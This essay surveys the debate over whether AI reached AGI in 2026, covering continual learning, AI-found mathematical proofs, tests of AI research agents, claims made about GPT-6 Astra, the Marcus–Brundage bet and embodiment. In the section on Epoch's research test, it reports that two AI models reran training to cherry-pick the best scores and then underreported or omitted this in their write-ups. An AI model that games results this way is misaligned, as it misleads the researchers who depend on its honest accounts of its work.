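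Much of the disagreement is about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge can be put into words. If nearly all of it can, a model can do the job by writing good notes and finding the right one in time, and new versions every few months can learn the rest. If much of it can't, as with playing the saxophone, the notes will get longer without improving the work. The board-game results have shifted the evidence towards Amodei's view since July, because models with fixed weights went from no improvement to nearly human improvement in about five months. They do not settle the matter, since a card game's lessons are unusually easy to write down.

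### An experiment that could decide it

In a better test, a system would do one real job for six months, and its developer would not be allowed to retrain it. For comparison, newly hired people and copies of the system with their memory wiped every night would do the same kind of work. The testers would assign cases at random so that a run of easy ones could not be mistaken for learning. They would change some of the firm's rules halfway through, as Asawa and colleagues did with their database. They would also keep checking whether the system was losing skills that the job does not use.

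At the end, the testers could take away the experienced system's notes and give them to a new copy. If the weights had stayed fixed, the experienced system would perform as it did on its first day, and the new copy would perform as well as the experienced system had with the notes. A system that had learned through its weights would keep much of its skill without the notes.

That would show where the learning is stored, but the rate of improvement matters more to an employer. If the system with notes levelled off after two weeks while the new recruits kept getting better, Hassabis would have strong evidence that something is missing. If the system were still improving as fast as the recruits in the sixth month, and had kept its other skills, it would be hard to explain why its fixed weights should disqualify it as an AGI.

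## Mathematical proof and original research in 2026

Most adults can learn a job in six months, but hardly any could prove an important new theorem. AI systems are much better at proving theorems than at learning jobs. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. That same month, the best models still miscounted objects in the pictures of Humanity's First Exam.

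So a system can reason far above human level in one field without being a full AGI. That might change if whatever made AI good at mathematics works equally well in other fields. Two tests of AI systems as researchers suggest that it doesn't yet, and offer some clues about why.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers produce reasoning models in post-training. They give a model a problem with a known answer, let it write several solutions, and have a program check each final answer. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program subtracts that average from each solution's score. The two right solutions get +0.75, so the program adjusts the weights to make their steps more probable. The six wrong ones get −0.25, so it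 makes their steps slightly less probable.

Nobody has to grade the individual steps. Over very many attempts, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a result with a second method, become more common.

If all eight solutions fail, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. They also need a check that the model cannot fool. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests, but it can't measure whether a research question was worth asking.

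### How agents and computer-checked proofs work together

A proof is harder to check than a numerical answer because a single error could be anywhere in hundreds of pages. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies thousands of standard definitions and results. Epoch AI points out that a written paper can cite a deep result, while a Lean proof must prove it if Mathlib doesn't include it. This can make Lean proofs extremely long.

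A reliable checker makes it practical to use thousands of agents. One agent can break a theorem into smaller claims for others to attempt in parallel, and the checker rejects bad proofs, so no agent has to trust another's work. If a single attempt at a claim succeeds one time in a thousand, the probability that 10,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In practice the chance of total failure is higher, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the one good proof among thousands of plausible bad ones.

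Lean checks only the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ slightly from what mathematicians meant. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the match between its Lean statements and the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". This is less of a worry for a famous problem, because Mathlib may already contain a statement that many people have examined.

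### What the systems proved, and what people contributed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

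Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, a *Quanta Magazine* column on AI and mathematics, that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents and that a long human research programme made the result possible. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. People therefore supplied at least the problem, the direction and the earlier mathematics, and perhaps the central method too.

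People contributed much less to the results OpenAI released on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, and most came from a single prompt. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders cannot check how much help the model had with the rest.

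Some of these solutions combined methods from distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians also get new results by using an old trick somewhere unexpected, but each of them knows only a few tricks well, while a model trained on nearly all of published mathematics has far more to try.

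The October release also included a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below *x* can therefore differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8), a limit that the full hypothesis would lower to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10^16, these limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

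Alpöge, a number theorist, announced the full proof on November 20. He had guided Claude through the work for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says the work took months and contrasts it with OpenAI's single prompts. Either way, an expert chose the problem and kept guiding Claude. It is hard to tell from the code how many of the ideas were his.

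He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that a second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

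The proof is correct, but people do not yet understand it. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a 265-page guide, and its second draft still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. This lack of understanding limits what mathematicians can do with the result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but was sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some.

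In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade, so AI was not mainly resolving conjectures that a single counterexample could refute.

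The count combines problems that AI solved alone with problems that people solved with a lot of AI help, so it doesn't show how often a person was essential. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) also calls the rate of solving listed problems a crude measure of progress. People wrote the lists, and mathematicians spend much of their time deciding what to define and what to ask. Still, djbinder's description of AI as "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems is fair if taken literally.

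### Two tests of open-ended research

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training other models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, without internet access, and asked them to beat a strong existing post-training method. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

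The result is a share of the human gain:

share = (AI method's score − starting score) / (SDPO's score − starting score)

For example, if the starting method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would get 15%, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's share. On a more generous reading, it got 35%, but its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye preferred to compare scores after similar amounts of time. Fable 5 got 2%, practically no improvement.

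Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

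Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't name SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but stopped after several bad results. No model matched the original paper, even when Epoch supplied the text. So the models had difficulty implementing the idea as well as finding it.

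Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on expert judgement instead of a score. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how language models take on personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resembles the data it is meant for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPUs, access to the open web and $3,000 for model use. The original authors then graded its paper from 1 to 6.

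The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The papers received grades of 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' main mistake was to settle on an answer too soon. The one working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and never went back to them although it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget.

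These results have weaknesses. They cover only two questions, and the graders already had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some leading members of the team disclosed that they were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself out of control. A repeat of the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness failed in much the same way, so the failure was probably not specific to one model or harness. But Opus 4.8 is old by December 2026 standards, and newer models have done far better on ARC-AGI-3.

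Epoch's test is more recent, but its 2% result for Fable 5 may be too low. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

Neither test implies that AI contributes little to research, much of which is engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Some forecasts of early AGI rely on such figures.

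### Checkable answers, choice of problem or lack of feedback

The contrast between mathematics and research seems to depend on whether results can be checked quickly, cheaply and reliably. Lean does not accept a wrong proof by chance, however many attempts a model makes. Models in Epoch's test could measure their progress with a number, but each measurement required a slow and expensive training run, and the score varied by chance. Where scoring is quick and dependable, as in speeding up the training of a small language model, agents have beaten human experts, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

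In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat describes it as unverified and contested. Lean could check the algebra in such a theory, but only observation can show whether it describes nature correctly.

Another possibility is that AI is good at solving problems but bad at choosing them. Mathematicians had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem long before any AI worked on them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested AI's ability to choose problems by having an agent pick its own questions and write five papers. AI reviewers thought the papers might suit a workshop but not a main conference, and rated their novelty low. This is weak evidence, because nobody had compared these reviewers' decisions with human ones.

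In the two larger tests, however, people had already chosen the questions, so a poor choice of question can't explain their results. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own. The agents went wrong later, when an idea failed and they had to decide whether to repair it, test it properly or start again. Mathematicians face such decisions too, but a team of agents with a checker can try thousands of routes and needs only one to work. An agent with six days to run costly experiments has to be right more often.

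How much of this deciding people still do is also disputed. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which ideas to pursue. But Anthropic puts the human share of "directional decisions" in its work with Claude at less than 10%, according to The Decoder. Both could be true, since a few early decisions can determine most of what follows.

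The agents got plenty of feedback during the projects, so the remaining explanation, that they lacked it, doesn't hold. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts over about 15 rounds and raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found most serious. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, yet the agents kept adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of changing the approach. Part of the trouble was that the reviews listed fatal flaws among many trivial ones. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

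AI feedback is much more useful in mathematics. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models.

The models may still have lacked feedback in training. A developer can have a program mark millions of mathematics problems, but no one can grade millions of six-day research projects. This is the first explanation applied to training instead of to the task, and I think it fits the evidence best.

 

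If so, the gap could close quickly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if a program could reliably judge research, developers could train models to do research much as they train them on mathematics. Nobody has built such a program, and a model in training would also be rewarded for finding ways to fool it. But djbinder recalls that in mid-2025, about 16 months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the big news was that AI could match the best high-school students at the Mathematical Olympiad.

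### Rediscovering general relativity

Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes a test of invention that Hassabis calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis has long said that an AGI should be able to come up with its own hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He wants a system that could have invented Go as well as play it brilliantly.

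The 1911 date is well chosen because the system would have most of the ingredients but would still have to connect them. By then Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light. Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain.

Examiners could also check much of the answer. The right theory accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession, and it predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight about twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911. A system that gave the 1911 figure would only be repeating its training data.

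The training would be harder to arrange, because leading models learn from trillions of tokens and there is much less digitised text from before 1912. A preface added later to a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could the examiner's question. Asking for a theory of gravity that treats it as curved space and time would reveal the main idea. Even asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity would show the system which problem was worth years of work.

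A more basic objection is that almost no human would pass, so requiring a pass would mean that nearly everyone lacks general intelligence. Thousands of physicists could read the same journals in 1911, but only Einstein found the theory. The mathematician David Hilbert came close to the final equations in 1915, after hearing Einstein lecture. Hassabis can reply that he defines AGI by the full range of human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's. On that definition, his test, like the one ARC Prize plans for invention, is closer to a test for Legg's full AGI than for minimal AGI.

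Passing would not prove that a system was an AGI either. The system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had managed to prove, still had ordinary weaknesses. But if the examiners gave no hints, a pass would be strong evidence against the view that AI can only solve problems that people have already stated precisely.

Testing a system on smaller discoveries would be fairer than asking it to repeat one of the rarest achievements in science. Examiners could choose several dozen discoveries made after a cutoff date, including some that more than one scientist made independently. They could give the system the same background reading as physics graduates who did not know the answers, then measure how often the system and the graduates each found something new.

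## The claim of September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang linked GPT-6 Astra to the arrival of AGI without offering a test for AGI. Hassabis's Einstein Test, by contrast, would give a clear pass or fail.

Brockman was the more cautious of the two. At the launch on September 3, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

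Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Huang's company, Nvidia, supplied the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false.

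It was also his second such claim of the year. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here (Fortune, 2026). That time he was using a definition Fridman had proposed, an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that the company would not have to last, and saw no chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia.

OpenAI's other leaders were less enthusiastic. On the day of Huang's post, the company published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who urged extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian magazine Information Age, though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

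### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10, the AGI Society compared the published evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI over the years. It found no generally accepted test, but many candidates, including these:

- The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.
- The Robot Student Test requires a robot to take university classes and earn a degree.
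- The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test puts a system in a series of computer-generated environments and measures how well it adapts.

Other items on the list are already familiar: the Turing test (or imitation game), the coffee test (making coffee in a stranger's home), Nilsson's standard of doing paid jobs, Google DeepMind's levels and ARC-AGI. The list also includes measures of the length of tasks an AI can finish, and older benchmarks for Atari games, robots and self-driving cars.

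Testers had run Astra on only some of these. ARC Prize had tested it on unfamiliar games, where it got the near-perfect score already described, and OpenAI had published results in mathematics, coding, computer use and office work. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. OpenAI's launch results include no trial with a robot, so they provide no evidence on the coffee test.

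The AGI Society also objected to crediting Astra with what other systems had done. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Similarly, GPT-4.5 produced the San Diego Turing test result. Astra could probably match it, but nobody had reported testing this.

Calling this pedantic is reasonable for the Turing test, because a newer model from the same company can usually do what an older one could. It is less reasonable for the proof, because the system that found it was stronger than the one Huang called AGI.

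### OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The company has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Next Web reported that Brockman meant the looser one, while the AGI Society found that he had not specified a definition. The looser phrase would be of little help in judging the claim. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to and what the systems have to be smarter at.

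The charter's definition is easier to apply, and Astra probably fails it, because much paid work is physical and the model cannot lift a patient or repair a roof. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A system that outperformed people at all of these jobs but no others would fall short of "most" work by either measure. These figures are only a rough guide, because a nurse also does paperwork, and a system could outperform nurses at that part of the job.

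OpenAI could reasonably say that it meant office work. Its own measure of that, GDPval, covers tasks from 44 mostly desk-based occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten the professionals in 83% of comparisons.

That is the strongest evidence for an AGI claim on the charter's terms, and it comes from a model older than Astra. However, tying with humans does not meet the charter's standard of outperforming them. The model also receives the files and instructions it needs for each task and produces one document, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which files are out of date. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that Astra's launch materials did not include a GDPval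 score, which is odd for a model that OpenAI promoted for professional work.

Johnson objects to the definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Caring for a parent, for example, counts only when someone is paid to do it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to reducing scientific and social goals to economic measures. I think these are good reasons not to treat the charter as a definition of intelligence. It is still fair to hold OpenAI to it.

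### Measuring tasks and whole jobs

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed another way to measure useful work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

To find the horizon, they fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. It can be written as

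chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *k* is 0.86. The model then has a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, an 80% chance on a task of about 1.6 hours and a 23% chance on one of 32 hours. An employer who needs work to be right at least four times out of five could therefore use the model only for tasks of up to about 1.6 hours.

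The horizon was doubling about every seven months when Kwa and colleagues published their paper. By February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Opus 4.6 came out about seven months before Astra, so its horizon is out of date as a measure of the best systems.

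A horizon of two working days doesn't mean that a model can do any two-day job. The tasks have clear instructions, and most have answers that a program can check. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who knew the code might finish several times faster.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI on whole jobs. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

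The best agent at the launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. METR had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. If its success rate fell with project length as in the example above, it should have completed roughly 20% of projects of the median length, so length alone doesn't explain the low completion rate. Many of the projects needed video, sound or 3D design, and the agents often delivered broken or incomplete files.

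Those scores are more than a year old, and we can infer little from them about how Astra would do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's results on two other tests of agents, AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, consists of office workflows that run across several business applications, such as moving a sales lead from one system to another under the company's rules. A program checks whether the right data ended up in the right place. OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam among its tests of computer use.

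| Model | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 48.7% |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, a large improvement for one new model, but it still failed most of the workflows. We can't tell how this compares with an office worker's performance, because the results include no human baseline and people make mistakes with customer records too.

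Newer models have not clearly changed this assessment. In Epoch AI's test of real tasks, described earlier, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The systems of late 2026 could do a lot of valuable work, often faster than people, but the evidence does not show that they outperformed people at most of it, which the charter's definition requires.

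The same launch results weaken the case for singling out Astra as AGI. Astra scored 61.2 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If overall performance is the standard, Claude Fable 5.1 had a stronger claim to be AGI than Astra did.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, and pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. Four of the tasks are for ordinary adults, two are for experts, and four would challenge the most capable people alive. The table groups the tasks in the order of the original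 list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write accurate and engaging biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
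| Human limit | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet makes purely financial sense for Brundage only if he is at least 10/11 (about 91%) confident that AI will succeed.

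Judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, as a person would study screenplays before writing one, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

In his first reaction to Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had met any of the criteria. The user gleem helped to collect that reaction in a Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*. A few days later, according to an unsigned online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, he allowed that Astra had met one or two. The judges' verdict is due after the end of 2027.

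Two of the tasks look close to solved. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are good evidence for the fourth, though "almost any new video game" includes fast ones with realistic graphics, while ARC Prize's games wait for the player to move. Turning proofs into checkable code also looks much easier than it did in 2024, since many of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs. The agreed version of this task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so it needs reliability as well as skill.

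The discovery task is harder to judge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is as great an achievement as most Nobel-winning work, but the task requires "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge guided Claude for weeks. OpenAI's October proofs mostly came from single prompts, but few people would call them paradigm-shifting. The judges will also have to decide what counts as prize quality for the books and screenplays, which prize juries disagree about every year.

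Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI. The numbers support this, because a system that did everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would succeed at only six tasks, so it would need at least two more that almost no human could manage. Marcus also helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

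This makes the list more useful for confirming AGI than for ruling it out. Eight successes would be hard to explain away, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but a system that completed only five could still be as general as most people. Marcus was right that Huang had given no evidence, but the ten tasks don't show that Huang was wrong.

### Whether AGI needs a body

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that their bet would not depend on advances in robot hardware. Earlier researchers included such tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions of AGI lost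 their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

Critics could call this lowering the standard to suit the machines. It also reflects a real difficulty in robotics. Tasks people find easy, such as turning a doorknob, are often harder for machines than calculations people find difficult, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

In the coffee test, for example, a robot has to find the kitchen, recognise a machine it has never seen, open cupboards and handle a full cup. Robots can now do parts of this. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data. But the company trained that model for robots, so its success is not evidence of whether Astra could do the same.

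In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that OpenAI built mainly for work on computers, and it weakens the view that language models have no physical skill. It is still far from a pass on the coffee test. A 39% failure rate would be too high for a robot in a home kitchen, and a simulated robot can drop a cup without breaking it and never has to deal with a worn motor or a wet floor.

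People who think AGI needs a body give two reasons. Some include physical work in the definition, as Gubrud did in 1997. Others think a mind cannot develop properly without a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system has to ground its ideas in the physical world through its own senses and actions.

Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues reject the first requirement, as does Legg, whose current test covers only cognitive tasks. The usual argument is that a person who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent. I find this a convincing argument against the definition but a weaker one against Brooks, because most paralysed people first learned about the world by moving through it.

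Brooks's claim is about how minds develop, so evidence can count against it. Language models have learned far more from text than one would expect from his argument. But the best models' remaining mistakes are concentrated in visual perception, which is roughly where a system without a body should be weakest. Training on video or in simulation might fix these mistakes without a physical robot, so they don't prove Brooks right.

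### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, made the best-known version of this case in a *Nature* comment in February 2026, seven months before Astra. They argued that by reasonable standards, including Turing's, the problem of creating AGI had been solved.

They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, meaning competence across many fields and more than superficial skill in them. In their view, a person can have it without being perfect or able to do everything. Marie Curie was not an expert in every science, but nobody doubts her general intelligence. It also doesn't require surpassing all humans, or working as a human brain does, since we would recognise intelligence in an alien with a very different body.

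Chen and colleagues apply to machines the standard of evidence we use with people. We never see another person's intelligence directly, but infer it from what the person says and does. By then, language models could hold conversations that people mistook for human ones, solve Olympiad problems, write working programs and help with research. Chen and colleagues argue that if a person did all this, we would not hesitate to call them intelligent, and that we therefore need a good reason to treat the machine differently.

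They answer the objection that the models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated through text and a synthetic voice. They also argue that models could be intelligent even if they only respond to requests, just as an oracle that spoke only when asked could be. And they suggest that even if models need much more data than a child, how models acquired their abilities may not matter once they have them.

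Agüera y Arcas also explains why language should have been enough. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess. He told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. They can also use other programs for tasks they do badly.

Astra strengthens the case considerably. In early 2026, a critic could point out that people learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in minutes while the best models scored under 1%, but that argument no longer held by September.

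I think the best reply is that the comparison with a human specialist fails because the gaps differ in kind. Curie lacked expertise in some fields because she specialised, and she could have studied them. A model that forgets everything between sessions unless its harness keeps notes lacks an ability that nearly every person has.

Defenders of the AGI claim can answer this with the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953, surgery for epilepsy left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and it would be strange to say that he had lost his general intelligence. But he could not live independently or learn an ordinary job. So his case supports Chen and colleagues if AGI means something like intelligence, but it supports their critics if AGI means the ability to replace a worker.

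Brockman gave a different answer in the Stratechery interview when asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously. He said it doesn't matter whether memory is in the weights or on a notepad, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. He found it remarkable how much had been achieved with written notes. This is sensible, and the recent board-game results support it, but it makes the claim that Astra is AGI depend on whether notes are enough for months of work, and nobody has shown that they are.

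A second reply concerns reliability. In his first reaction to Astra, Marcus called it impressive and "a genuine advance", but thought the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The experiments on AI research fit that prediction well, though they used earlier models. Chen and colleagues can correctly reply that people are unreliable too, but people's mistakes are easier to anticipate, and an employer can usually tell which tasks not to give someone.

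Goertzel's objection is weaker. He told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark. But a system that could do everything Goertzel does at work would be well above the human average. His complaint about creativity counts against calling Astra AGI only if AGI requires more originality than most people have.

Some psychologists reject the question. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argued that different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, asking whether Astra has general intelligence is a bit like asking whether a vehicle is good without saying what it is for.

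### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some of the dispute is about what Astra can do, and tests could settle that part. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Results from Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions suggest he was right, since even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was not consistently correct, although nobody has published scores for eight-year-olds. Tests could also show whether Astra can run an office workflow without supervision and whether its notes would let it keep improving at a job for six months.

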